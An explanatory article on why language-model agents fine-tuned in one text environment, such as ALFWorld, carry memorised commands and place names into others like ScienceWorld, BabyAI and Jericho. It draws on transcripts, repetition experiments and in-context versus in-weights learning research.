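# How fine-tuned language-model agents carry memorised actions and place names into new environments

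## Agents, environments and the commands they accept

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in repeated turns. It writes a command, a program executes the command and returns the result as text, and the model reads the result before writing the next command. The program is the agent's environment. It may simulate a kitchen, a school laboratory or a web shop, and it accepts only the commands its programmers built in. Developers often fine-tune a model on records of successful attempts in one environment, and the tuned agent usually does much better there. But in a second environment, the agent sometimes keeps using commands and place names from the first, even though its prompt lists the new ones. The second environment cannot execute these commands, which are called *carried-over actions*.

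Most of the evidence comes from small, text-based toy environments. They are convenient to study because every command and reply is recorded, and anyone can check a command against the list in the prompt.

### One turn of the loop

Xi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *AgentGym*, describe the loop in the usual formal terms. The agent receives an instruction $u$. At each turn $t$ it writes a thought $h_t$, which is a line or two of reasoning, and then an action $a_t$. The environment changes its hidden state and returns an observation $o_t$. The loop runs until the agent finishes the task or uses up its turns, and the full record

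$$\tau = (h_1, a_1, o_1, \ldots, o_{T-1}, h_T, a_T)$$

is a trajectory. The habit of writing a thought before each action comes from ReAct, a prompting format of 2022 that nearly all of this work uses.

Here is an invented episode in ALFWorld, a simulated household. The prompt lists the permitted commands and gives the instruction *put a clean mug in cabinet*. An opening observation places the agent in the middle of a room and names the furniture: a cabinet 1, a countertop 1, a sinkbasin 1. The agent writes the thought that mugs tend to be on countertops, then the action `go to countertop 1`. The program moves the agent and returns a new observation: *You arrive at countertop 1. On the countertop 1, you see a mug 1, and a apple 1.* That completes one turn. Over the next few turns, the agent writes `take mug 1 from countertop 1`, goes to the sink, writes `clean mug 1 with sinkbasin 1`, and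 carries the mug to the cabinet, which it must open before putting the mug inside.

Suppose the agent at the countertop writes `pick up mug 1` instead. A person would understand this, but the parser, which matches incoming text against a fixed set of templates, has a template for `take … from …` and none for `pick up`. The mug stays where it is and the reply is *Nothing happens*. An action in these worlds is a string of text, and it has an effect only if the parser can match its wording to a template and its nouns to objects that are present. `go to drawer 1` also fails in a kitchen without a drawer.

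### Four text environments

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) rebuilds the household scenes of ALFRED, a benchmark for simulated robots, as text games. Its six types of task include moving an object and heating, cooling or washing an object before moving it. Commands combine a verb with numbered objects and furniture, as in `heat potato 1 with microwave 1`.

*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) simulates a house of ten locations, including a workshop and a greenhouse, for 30 tasks from the elementary-school science curriculum, such as finding out whether a metal fork conducts electricity. Its 25 actions and roughly 200 types of object give about 200,000 possible commands per step, nearly all of them pointless. The parser accepts both `move to` and `go to`, and prompts the agent to clarify ambiguous commands. Some of the furniture also appears in ALFWorld. The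 paper's sample kitchen has a sink, a fridge and a counter with a drawer, so a reader can't tell from the word "drawer" alone in a ScienceWorld transcript where the agent learned it.

**BabyAI.** *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) introduced a grid of rooms containing coloured balls, boxes, keys and doors, where agents follow instructions such as "put a ball next to the blue door". The original has seven primitive actions (turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle, done), and its observations are arrays of numbers. Language models therefore need a text wrapper, and wrappers differ in the commands they accept. *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses only primitive actions, while the version in the evaluation suite AgentBoard adds compound commands such as `go through blue locked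 door 2`.

**WebShop.** The agent reads a description of a product and has to find and buy a match in a simulated shop stocked with over a million real Amazon products. It has two commands, one to search and one to click a button on the current page.

Three of these worlds contain objects to handle, and the table sets their wordings side by side. The ALFWorld forms come from a prompt in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026), the ScienceWorld forms from Wang and colleagues, and the BabyAI forms from Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*

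| Intention | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | BabyAI (text version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move | `go to [object]` | `go to LOC` | `go to red ball 1`, `move forward` |
| Pick something up | `take [object] from [object]` | `pick up OBJ` | `pickup red ball 1` |
| Put it down | `put [object] on [object]` | `put down OBJ`, `move OBJ to OBJ` | `drop` |
| Open | `open [object]` | `open OBJ` | `toggle` |
| Switch on | `toggle [object]` | `activate OBJ` | none |

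Commands that partly match across environments are more likely to mislead an agent than commands that plainly differ. `toggle` switches on a lamp in ALFWorld and opens a door in BabyAI. `go to` exists in all three environments, but it takes a piece of furniture in ALFWorld and a location such as the kitchen or the hallway in ScienceWorld. An agent can therefore carry over a command with a valid verb but the wrong noun.

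Published command lists for a single environment also differ. The ALFWorld prompt used for the table has `toggle`, while the list in the 2026 study by Xi and colleagues replaces it with `use` and adds `slice`. Whether an action is invalid therefore depends on each experiment's prompt and parser.

The agent sees these actions only through the *interface*, which consists of their names, descriptions and call formats as shown in the prompt. A ScienceWorld training prompt in *State2State* (2026) pairs each action with a description, for instance `activate OBJ` with "activate a device". A model could use an unfamiliar command from its description alone, but after seeing the command many times in training, it can rely on the name.

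The environments also differ in how much help they give after a mistake. ALFWorld returns *Nothing happens* for every invalid action, and also for valid ones that change nothing, so the agent cannot tell whether the verb, the word order or the object was at fault. Shridhar and colleagues noticed that an agent which always picks its most probable output then tends to repeat the failed command. After a failure, they had the agent generate alternative wordings and try the five best in order until one worked. The text version of BabyAI instead lists the currently available actions in each observation, and the agent need only copy one. One such list that Xi and colleagues print has fifteen entries. ScienceWorld's simulator can also supply valid actions, but researchers decide whether the agent gets them. A bad habit that wastes one turn in BabyAI could plausibly use up a whole episode in ALFWorld.

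Invalid actions predate the carry-over problem and occur even when the environment stays the same. Wang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model on 211,092 examples from ScienceWorld and tested it in the same environment. Its free-form commands were so often invalid or useless that it scored zero, and the researchers had to restrict it to the simulator's list of valid actions.

### Two ways of training an agent

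*Agent tuning* is supervised fine-tuning on recorded trajectories, also known as behavioural cloning or trajectory-SFT. For AgentGym, Xi and colleagues collected attempts by strong models such as GPT-4-Turbo and by human annotators, filtered them by reward or correctness, and kept 6,130, of which 500 came from ALFWorld. Training then maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log \pi_\theta(h_t \mid e,u,c_{t-1}) + \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid e,u,c_{t-1},h_t)\big],$$

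where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to a piece of text, $e$ is the environment, and $c_{t-1}$ is everything that happened before turn $t$. In plain words: show the model the record up to some point, and adjust its weights so that the thought and action which actually came next become more probable. The observations serve as context and the model does not learn to produce them. No environment has to run during this training. The target is the recorded wording, `take mug 1 from countertop 1`, down to the last token.

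*Reinforcement fine-tuning* puts the agent into a live environment. The agent makes its own attempts, the environment scores them, and the training algorithm raises the probability of what the agent wrote in the better ones. The 2026 study by Xi and colleagues uses an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) with eight attempts at each task. Each attempt $i$ gets an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_8)}{\text{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_8)},$$

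where $R_i$ is its reward. If two attempts succeed with reward 1 and six fail with reward 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The successes then get an advantage of about +1.7 and the failures about −0.6. If all eight fail there is no difference to learn from. No reference wording enters the calculation. A command counts only through the reward of the attempt that contains it, so a harmless invalid action in a successful attempt gets reinforced along with everything else.

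### Held-in, held-out, success and progress

An environment is *held-in* for an agent that was trained on it and *held-out* for any other agent. For example, BabyAI is held-in for the AgentGym agent but held-out for an agent trained only on ALFWorld.

Shridhar and colleagues divide ALFWorld's test sets into "seen" and "unseen". The unseen set has new rooms and layouts but uses exactly the same commands, so an agent that has memorised the command list can still rely on it there. Only a change of environment or interface can expose this memorisation.

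The two recurring scores are *success rate*, the share of tasks the agent completes, and *progress rate*, which gives credit for intermediate milestones. Shridhar and colleagues give an example of this kind of partial credit. The task "put a hot potato on the countertop" has three conditions (something heated, a potato on the countertop, and a heated potato on the countertop), so an agent that delivers a cold potato earns one third. The two scores can differ widely. In *AgentRefine* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a general chat model from Meta, completed 7.8% of ScienceWorld tasks but had a progress rate of 41.1%. Neither score counts invalid actions, so a low score doesn't show whether the agent carried over commands, planned poorly, or understood everything but ran out of turns.

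### How memorisation came under suspicion

Agent tuning became popular with AgentTuning (2023), which mixed trajectories with ordinary conversation data to preserve the model's general abilities. In the AgentGym tests, its 7-billion-parameter model scored 71% on ALFWorld, compared with 2% for the untuned Llama-2 chat model of the same size. On BabyAI, which it had not trained on, it scored 0.49 out of 100, but the untuned model scored only 0.23, so tuning could hardly have lowered the score. Agent-FLAN (2024) refined the trajectory data, and AgentGym (2024) widened the range of training environments, which raised scores on BabyAI and ScienceWorld largely because the models were now trained on them. The harm from tuning became visible with a stronger starting model. When Fu and colleagues rebuilt Agent-FLAN on Llama 3, it reached 67.2% success on ALFWorld, against 22.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.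 On the four held-out environments, weighted by number of tasks, their figures work out at about 12% for Agent-FLAN and 23% for the chat model. Some of that gap may come from the chat model's extensive general instruction training. Fu and colleagues nonetheless attributed the poor held-out results to agents memorising which action followed which observation in the training data, instead of working out the right action from the task in front of them. Their own method, AgentRefine, trains on trajectories in which the agent makes mistakes and corrects them.

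## What carried-over commands and places look like

Fu and colleagues relied partly on transcripts to diagnose memorisation. The most detailed one comes from a run of Agent-FLAN in ScienceWorld. Agent-FLAN's training data included ALFWorld but not ScienceWorld. The agent had to find a metal fork "located around the bedroom", take its temperature with a thermometer from the kitchen, and put the fork in an orange box if it was above 0 °C.

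After a few turns the agent was in the kitchen. In its sixth thought, it wrote that it needed to find the fork there, perhaps in the drawer or on the countertop, although the task had named the bedroom. It wrote `go to drawer`, then `go to countertop`, then `inventory`, which lists what the agent is carrying. By turn 12 it had run out of places to check and decided to give up. It wrote `task restart`, then repeated it on turns 13 and 14.

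Fu and colleagues write that the drawer, the countertop and the format `go to {place}` do not exist in ScienceWorld, and that the agent produced them because it had memorised the ALFWorld data.

### Are the words really foreign?

Part of this account is wrong, because Wang and colleagues built ScienceWorld with both drawers and a `go to` command. *AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the evaluation suite that Fu and colleagues adapted, lists the command in its prompt and demonstrates it with `go to kitchen`. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) also uses it in a demonstration. But Fu and colleagues wrote the action as `go {obj}`, without the *to*, and the prompt in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) has `go (location)`. So the environment accepted `go to`, but these two prompts didn't list it.

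In ScienceWorld, an agent can't walk up to a piece of furniture, because `go to` takes only locations. To search a drawer, the agent has to open it or look in it. In ALFWorld, an agent finds out what is on a countertop by going to it. The command `go to drawer` therefore follows ALFWorld's way of searching, but uses a valid ScienceWorld verb and names an object that may well be in the room.

The best evidence for ALFWorld as the source is the word *countertop*. ScienceWorld's sample kitchen has a *counter*, while ALFWorld's kitchens have `countertop 1`, `countertop 2` and so on. But *countertop* is also ordinary English, and the agent left out the number that ALFWorld attaches to every piece of furniture. If it had been reproducing its training data word for word, it would have written `go to countertop 1`, as it does in an ALFWorld transcript that Fu and colleagues print.

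The agent may have made up `task restart`, much as web agents sometimes try to click buttons that aren't on the page. The command probably doesn't come from ALFWorld. Neither ALFWorld nor ScienceWorld lists a command for restarting, though ScienceWorld has a `task` command that repeats the task description.

An untuned model might also have tried the drawer first, since people keep forks there. In an ALFWorld transcript from *ReAct* (2022), a prompted model with no agent tuning had to find a knife, and its list of likely places began with cabinets, drawers and countertops. The opening observation had already named those places, so the transcript is evidence of where a language model would look for cutlery, but not of what it would call those places in ScienceWorld.

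Running the untuned model on the same fork task with the same prompt would settle this, but Fu and colleagues' case study compares Agent-FLAN only with their own agent, AgentRefine. AgentRefine followed the prompt's wording and wrote `go bedroom`, which failed because the kitchen had no door to the bedroom. It then went to the hallway, looked around, saw the open bedroom door and went through it. A tuned agent could evidently use the format in the prompt, so Agent-FLAN's extra *to* looks a little more like a habit from training.

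In another experiment in the same paper, Fu and colleagues removed the 672 ALFWorld samples from Agent-FLAN's 34,440 and retrained the model. Its success rate on ALFWorld fell from 67.2% to 1.5%. On ScienceWorld, its success rate rose from 1.1% to 2.2%, which is one more task out of 90, and its progress rate rose from 10.9% to 12.1%, still far below the untuned chat model's 41.1%. If ALFWorld's words had been the main obstacle, removing them from the training data should have closed much more of that gap. So the carry-over in the fork transcript may be real, but it explains little of the agent's low score in ScienceWorld. The success rate on BabyAI rose more, from 25.0% to 32.1%, so the ALFWorld data may have done some harm there.

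### Why one failed command leads to more

The same agent also got stuck in Jericho, a collection of text adventure games. The player is a prisoner on a ship and has to get from a locked cell to the corridor without getting caught. Agent-FLAN had already found a key when it wrote that it should go back to the cell, where it still was, and try to find the key again. `go to cell` brought the reply *You can't see any such thing.* The agent then wrote `check valid actions`, and the published transcript notes that it repeated this to the end. (In their text, Fu and colleagues describe a loop of both commands.)

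The movement commands in Ma and colleagues' Jericho prompt are directions such as `go north` and `go up`, so `go to cell` has the ALFWorld format, with a noun from the task description. `check valid actions` is one of the commands the prompt lists. It returns the actions that work at that point, which is useful to a confused agent, but Agent-FLAN kept requesting them instead of choosing one. Because `check valid actions` is itself a valid command, a count of invalid actions would miss most of this failure.

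Fu and colleagues found this pattern in other held-out tasks. After one wrong action, tuned agents kept making the same kind of error for a while, whatever the environment returned. This is partly because language models tend to repeat strings already in their prompt, and a failed command becomes part of the prompt. The program that runs the agent adds each command and its reply to the transcript, which the agent reads before it writes the next command.

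Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this effect in six small instruction-tuned models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, that were using tools in a simulated office. Each test item froze a transcript $C$ just before a call $a$ that was bound to fail, for example because it lacked a required argument. Gumaan compared the log-probability of that call before and after the transcript recorded the failure:

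$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C \oplus (a, o)).$$

Here $o$ is the error message and $\oplus$ means appending to the transcript. If the model learned from the error, the failed call would become less likely and $G$ would be positive. $G$ was negative for all six models. It averaged −17.4, or about −1.03 per token, so the odds of each token in the failed call rose by a factor of 2.8 on average. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

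To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that mentioned neither success nor failure, and most of the effect remained. The failed call's own wording accounted for 83% of the effect, and the information that the call had failed made little difference. Telling the models not to repeat failed calls didn't help, but replacing the failed call in the transcript with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect.

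This fits the text environments well. ALFWorld's *Nothing happens* is close to a neutral acknowledgement, so an agent there has a strong tendency to repeat itself and gets very little information to counter it. Gumaan also found that, because the correct call shares most of its tokens with the failed one, it too became more likely after a failure, though by much less. Similar copying could explain why Agent-FLAN followed `go to drawer` with `go to countertop`, which changes only the noun.

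It is unclear how strong the effect is in a model of Agent-FLAN's size. The smallest version has 7 billion parameters, and in each model family that Gumaan tested at more than one size, the largest model showed a weaker effect than the smallest. When Gumaan's models always chose their most probable token, they repeated the failed call exactly in 19% of cases on average, but nearly all of those repeats came from one family, SmolLM2, and Llama-3.2-1B never repeated the call. This way of choosing tokens does not explain Agent-FLAN's low score either. When Fu and colleagues let it sample its output at random, its progress rate in ScienceWorld averaged 11.1% over ten runs, about the same as before.

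Gumaan's models looped even though they were ordinary chat models, so a loop in a transcript is weak evidence that an agent has memorised another environment. The first `go to` might come from training, and the agent might then have copied it to produce the later ones.

### Memorised routes

An agent can also carry over a habit without writing any invalid commands. In *Align While Search*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) had agents look for objects in simulated households, with a different room layout and target location in each run. Even an untuned model, GPT-4o-mini, was repetitive, with only 21% of its action sequences distinct. The researchers then fine-tuned an agent on expert trajectories and tested it in homes where the layout resembled the training homes but the objects were in other places. In 84.5% of the searches, it went through the rooms in the same order as in training.

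Bae and colleagues note that more than half of the failures happened in searches that followed a training route, but this does not show that the route caused them. If 84.5% of all searches follow a training route, about 84.5% of the failures should fall among them even if the route is harmless. A fixed route can also be a good one. On ALFWorld, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 81.3% of tasks, compared with 46.2% for the untuned version.

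Bae and colleagues also tested more directly whether the tuned agent learns from what it sees. At each step, they took the probabilities that the fine-tuned Llama model gave to inspecting each location and calculated their entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread out and low when they concentrate on a few places. As an agent rules places out, its entropy should fall. The tuned agent's entropy fell in 59% of its successful searches. The researchers' own method keeps an explicit estimate of where the object might be and picks the check expected to narrow this down most. With that method and the same model, the figure was 84%. The comparison is loose, because the tuned agent has no explicit estimate and the researchers had to infer one from its choice of actions. But it suggests that the agent often took little notice of what it had found.

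Memorised routes and memorised names need different tests. Every command in a repeated route is valid, so detecting one requires moving the objects rather than counting invalid actions. Moving the objects won't expose a memorised name, because `go to kitchen` works wherever the fork is. That requires changing the names. When Fu and colleagues reworded some of ALFWorld's commands, Agent-FLAN kept writing the old ones. The fork transcript may contain some of both, since the agent went from one piece of furniture to the next, as in ALFWorld, and used ALFWorld's word for the counter.

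### Sorting invalid actions

It helps to work out what is wrong with an invalid action before asking where it came from. One can go through the questions below in order and stop at the first *yes*. "Foreign" means only that the current environment doesn't have the word, wherever the agent got it.

| Question | Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the environment lack this verb? | Foreign verb | `heat potato 1 with microwave 1` in ScienceWorld |
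| Does it lack this place or object? | Foreign place | `go to countertop` in a kitchen that has a counter |
| Does the command break the verb's template? | Wrong format | `go to drawer` in ScienceWorld, where `go to` needs a location |
| Would the same command work in another situation? | Valid form but impossible now | `go bedroom` from a kitchen with no door to the bedroom |

When a command with a valid form fails, the cause is usually that the agent is wrong about where it is or what it is holding, so the command is unlikely to be carried over. Other kinds of failed command can reasonably be called carried over only if they meet three conditions.

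A carried-over verb, format or place name has to occur somewhere in the agent's full training data. ALFWorld supplied only 2% of Agent-FLAN's samples, so concluding that the agent invented `task restart` would require first searching the other 98% for it.

A carried-over command or place name appears nowhere in the current prompt, including the command list, the examples and everything the environment has returned so far. The examples need checking because they can contain commands that are missing from the list. Ma and colleagues' system prompts for ALFWorld and BabyAI both illustrate the output format with `put down cup`, although neither environment's command list contains `put down`. Their ALFWorld list has `toggle`, but the worked example beneath it turns on a lamp with `use desklamp 3`. An agent that writes `put down` in BabyAI may therefore have copied it from the prompt.

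A carried-over command or place name is rare in the untuned model. To check this, the untuned model should get the same tasks, prompt and number of turns as the tuned one. It is best to count each distinct invalid action once per attempt, since copying can repeat one mistake twenty times. For Agent-FLAN, an even better baseline is the version that Fu and colleagues retrained without the ALFWorld samples. If that version also writes `go to countertop` in ScienceWorld, the habit didn't come from ALFWorld.

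## Why training in one environment can reward memory over reading

An agent's prompt lists the commands that the environment accepts. If the list is the same in every training prompt, the agent can do as well in training by memorising the commands as by reading them from the prompt. Training on thousands of these prompts may therefore not teach it to consult the list.

### A tie in the training loss

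Maximising the agent-tuning objective $J(\theta)$ is the same as minimising its negative, the loss. With the interface text written separately as $i$, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log \pi_\theta(h_t \mid i,u,c_{t-1}) + \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid i,u,c_{t-1},h_t)\big].$$

As before, $u$ is the instruction, $c_{t-1}$ is the earlier turns, and $h_t$ and $a_t$ are the thought and action. The lower the probability the model assigns to a recorded action, the more that action adds to the loss.

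Now suppose that every training example has the same interface text, $i_0$. Take any policy $\pi$ (a rule that assigns probabilities to actions) that reads this text. One can construct a second policy, $q$, with the contents of the text built in:

$$q(a \mid u,c,h) = \pi(a \mid i_0,u,c,h).$$

The policy $q$ ignores the interface in the prompt, but on the training data it gives every action and thought the same probability as $\pi$ does, so the two policies have the same loss. Reading the interface therefore can't bring the loss below what a policy could reach without reading it. The interface text $i$ never changes in the training data, so it removes none of the uncertainty about the next action $a$. That is, $H(a \mid x) - H(a \mid x, i) = 0$, where $x$ is everything else the model sees and $H$ is the average uncertainty.

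For example, suppose the recorded action is `go to countertop 1`. The reading policy finds the movement command in the list and gives its name, `go to`, a probability of 0.95. The remembering policy gives `go to` a probability of 0.95 whatever the list contains. Both have a loss of $-\ln 0.95 \approx 0.051$ on the verb. Then the developers rename the command to `move to` in the prompt and the parser, and change nothing else.

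| Policy | Correct verb in training: `go to` | Correct verb after renaming: `move to` |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | probability 0.95, loss 0.051 | probability 0.95, loss 0.051 |
| Remembering | probability 0.95, loss 0.051 | probability 0.01, loss 4.6 |

The remembering policy's loss is now 90 times as high, and 95% of the time it writes a verb that the parser rejects. More training on the old interface would not have revealed the difference, but if 1% of the training examples had used `move to`, the remembering policy's average loss would have been 0.097, nearly twice the reading policy's.

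The same tie arises when training uses rewards. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) point out in *One Task, Many Interfaces* that, under a fixed interface, a policy that reads the tool descriptions makes the same calls and earns the same reward as one that relies on familiar names. They class the problem as *shortcut learning*, in which a model relies on a feature that merely accompanies the right answer in training. A standard example is an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them. The policy that relies on names can still solve new tasks under the same interface, so the problem is different from fitting noise in the training examples.

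A real agent can mix the two policies. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, call these routes to a good score *semantic learning* and *interface shortcut*, and their renaming tests suggest that trained agents use some of both. The loss argument can't predict the mixture because both policies have the same loss. The mixture depends on other things, such as where the model starts and which policy is easier to learn.

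### When small transformers stop reading

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, studied a similar choice between reading and memory. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences of handwritten characters. Each sequence had eight characters with number labels, then a ninth for the model to label. Each kind of character kept the same label throughout training. In many sequences, three of the first eight characters were the same kind as the ninth. The model could then copy the label from the sequence (*in-context learning*) or recall it from earlier training (*in-weights learning*).

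The researchers tested whether the model was reading labels from the sequence or remembering them from training. They gave it unfamiliar characters with arbitrary labels, which it could label correctly only by reading the sequence. They also gave it familiar characters that had not appeared earlier in the sequence, so it had to rely on memory. Models read more when the training data had 1,600 kinds of character instead of 100, which made each kind rarer, and when the same kind could have different labels in different sequences. Frequent repetition and fixed labels favoured memory. A model learned to do both when a few kinds were very common and many were rare.

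ALFWorld's verbs look like data that favour memory, because there are only about ten of them, their names never change, and the common ones recur often. The furniture varies more from room to room, so the agent has to read the opening observation to find out whether there is a `countertop 2`. If the analogy holds, agents should memorise verbs and formats more readily than the contents of a particular room.

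Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, repeated the experiment with up to a hundred times as many training steps. The models could solve every training sequence either by reading the labels in it or by recalling them from memory. They first learned to read the labels, then gradually came to rely on memory instead, while the training loss kept falling. Deeper models did the same. Training on more kinds of character slowed the change, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it. The models changed even though reading would still have been enough to solve every training example.

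One possible reason is that memory becomes more accurate with practice. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, describe the model's prediction as a mixture,

$$f(\tilde{x}) = \alpha(\tilde{x})\,g(x) + (1-\alpha(\tilde{x}))\,h(\tilde{x}),$$

where $x$ is the item to label and $\tilde{x}$ is the item together with its context. The predictor $g$ uses memory, $h$ copies from the context, and the weight $\alpha$ shifts towards whichever makes smaller errors. The loss from imperfect memory shrinks roughly as $\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\ln N}{N}$, where $C$ is the number of possible labels and $N$ is how often the model has seen the item. With ten labels, this is about 0.21 after 100 examples and 0.004 after 10,000. Copying has an error that more practice doesn't remove, because the context also contains irrelevant labels. (In a command list,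 most entries are irrelevant at any given step.) As this predicts, small transformers switched to memory sooner for common items than for rare ones. The theory leaves open why memory also won in the 2023 experiment, where both routes could in principle be equally accurate.

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that a hybrid of memory and reading had replaced reading in a two-layer model. The model picked the label it had learned for a character only if that label appeared somewhere in the sequence, though it could be beside the wrong character. When the label was missing, the model did barely better than chance.

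An agent with this hybrid habit would look for familiar names in the command list and use them with their old meanings. If developers swapped the names `open` and `close`, it would keep using both as before. But it would not write a command that is missing from the prompt, and carried-over actions are by definition missing. So the most detailed account of how small models come to rely less on reading the prompt doesn't explain the failure seen in agents.

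The same study found that reading lasted when the labelled example was identical to the image to be labelled, which made the two easy to match. Command lists rarely offer such an exact match. To heat water in ScienceWorld, for example, an agent has to work out from the description of `activate OBJ` that this command will turn on the stove.

### From small models to agents

These experiments show that a model can stop reading even when reading works, and they identify features of the data that make this more likely. They don't show how far or how fast this would happen in an agent, because the small models began with random weights and learned a single labelling task, whereas an agent begins as a language model that already follows written instructions, and its fine-tuning is usually short. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, lists initial conditions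 among the factors that decide whether a model ends up memorising or reading.

Agents get a lot of practice with each verb. Nearly every ALFWorld task involves going to an object and then going somewhere else with it, so the 500 ALFWorld trajectories in AgentGym should contain at least about a thousand uses of `go to`.

Chan, Chen and colleagues also tried a real language model, Gemini Nano 1, with 1.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on eight questions about where people live, including one whose answer was that Kaitlyn lives in Kingston. Then they wrote in the prompt that Kaitlyn lives in Kjheergg, an invented city, and asked where she lives. With prompts like this, the original model always gave the city in the prompt, but the fine-tuned model sometimes gave the memorised one. When the prompt named a well-known city, Toronto, the fine-tuned model almost always followed the prompt.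 The experiment is tiny, and it differs from agent tuning because its training questions gave no clue to the answer, so the model had to memorise, whereas an agent in training can read the command list instead.

### When the prompt contradicts memory

Research on instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on written requests and good responses, is closer in scale to agent training. In *Context-Parametric Inversion* (2024), Goyal, Baek and colleagues fine-tuned three models of about 7 billion parameters and tested during training whether the models would follow a prompt that contradicted what they had learned earlier. For Llama 2 trained on the TULU dataset, the share of answers that followed the prompt rose from 30% to about 60% and then fell to about 35%. Scores on standard benchmarks kept improving long after that share began to fall.

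The researchers looked for the cause using another dataset, Alpaca. The fall still occurred when they removed training examples that overlapped with the test facts, and when they kept only examples that came with a context, such as a passage to read. But it almost disappeared when they removed the quarter of examples whose answers the model could predict most easily without the context.

Goyal and colleagues argue that different examples drive learning at different times. At first, the model does badly on examples that require the context, and these have the largest effect on its weights, so it learns to use the context. After that, further changes to its weights come mostly from examples where the context only repeats what the model already knows. The model can reduce its loss on these by relying more on memory. Goyal and colleagues proved that this happens in a one-layer transformer under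 simplifying assumptions. They also showed that an example that requires the context at first can stop requiring it during training, because the model memorises the answer.

A fixed command list could also become redundant during training. A model new to ALFWorld needs it to find out whether the command is `take` or `pick up`, but after enough examples the answer is in the model's weights.

The earlier turns of a trajectory make the command list even more redundant. By the fifth action, `go to` has usually appeared already, so the model can copy it from an earlier turn. Only the first use of each command in a trajectory has to come from the list or from memory. Researchers could test how much a tuned agent needs the list by deleting it from the training prompts and measuring how much the loss rises on those first uses.

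Instruction tuning may make models rely less on the prompt without destroying their ability to use it. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions. When the prompt made a short false claim, for instance that Lionel Messi plays basketball, the base models followed it in 65% to 87% of cases and the tuned models in 22% to 37%. When a longer, coherent passage made the same claim, all the models followed it at least 88% of the time. Largely the same attention heads (the parts of a transformer that bring in information from elsewhere in the text) mattered before and after tuning, but their strength changed. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, found that tuned models got worse at using information from the prompt when the prompt was in the chat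 template, the standard markup that separates the user's turns from the model's.

Findings about facts may not fully apply to commands, though, because a model has good reason to doubt that Messi plays basketball but no comparable reason to doubt that a command is called `move to`. The evidence on instruction tuning is also mixed. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) finds that training after pretraining shifts the balance between memory and context inconsistently across model families. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single source in the prompt at least 94% of the time. *Task Matters* (2025) finds that conflicts between memory and prompt have little effect on tasks that require little stored knowledge. Choosing a command from a list is probably such a task.

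Ordinary instruction tuning is unlikely to make a model ignore its command list, because instruction datasets contain many different contexts. Agent tuning carries a greater risk because its data are much narrower. ALFWorld trajectories, for example, can repeat the same command list hundreds of times.

### Telling look-alike environments apart

When an agent trains in more than one environment, the interface text varies and can help it predict the next action. Searching a drawer, for example, takes different commands in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. To do well in both, an agent must keep track of which environment it is in, something an agent trained only on ALFWorld never has to do.

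Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a general version of this point, which they call a separation theorem. It concerns two environments that share a state which any good policy is likely to reach. At that state, the actions that are good in one environment are bad in the other. The agent gets no label for its environment and chooses actions using a memory computed from its history. If it is close to optimal in both environments, the probability distributions of its memory at the shared state must differ by at least

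$$\mathrm{TV} \ge 1 - \eta_1 - \eta_2, \qquad \eta_k = \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}}{\rho\,\gamma^{t_k}\,\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}.$$

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The agent's performance falls short of the best possible by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$, and $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ is the smallest loss from a wrong action at the shared state. A good policy reaches that state with probability at least $\rho$, and $\gamma^{t_k}$ discounts later rewards. If $\rho = 1$, $\gamma^{t_k} = 0.9$, $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}} = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}} = 0.045$, then each $\eta$ is 0.1 and the distance is at least 0.8.

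The proof uses the fact that an agent with the same memory in two environments chooses each action with the same probability in both. If the right action differs between them, an agent that picks the right action 90% of the time in one environment will pick the right action at most 10% of the time in the other.

The researchers tested this in a small grid world where a corridor leads to a fork. The up and down controls work normally in one version and are reversed in the other. Choosing randomly at the fork would succeed half the time. An agent without memory succeeded only 19% of the time, because conflicting training from the two versions often left it wavering at the fork. An agent that could see a short window of its recent steps succeeded 88% of the time. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to identify the version from an agent's internal state. When the agent first reached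 the fork, the classifier did no better than chance, since nothing in the corridor reveals how the controls work. After an agent with memory had tried one arm and come back, the classifier was right at least 97% of the time.

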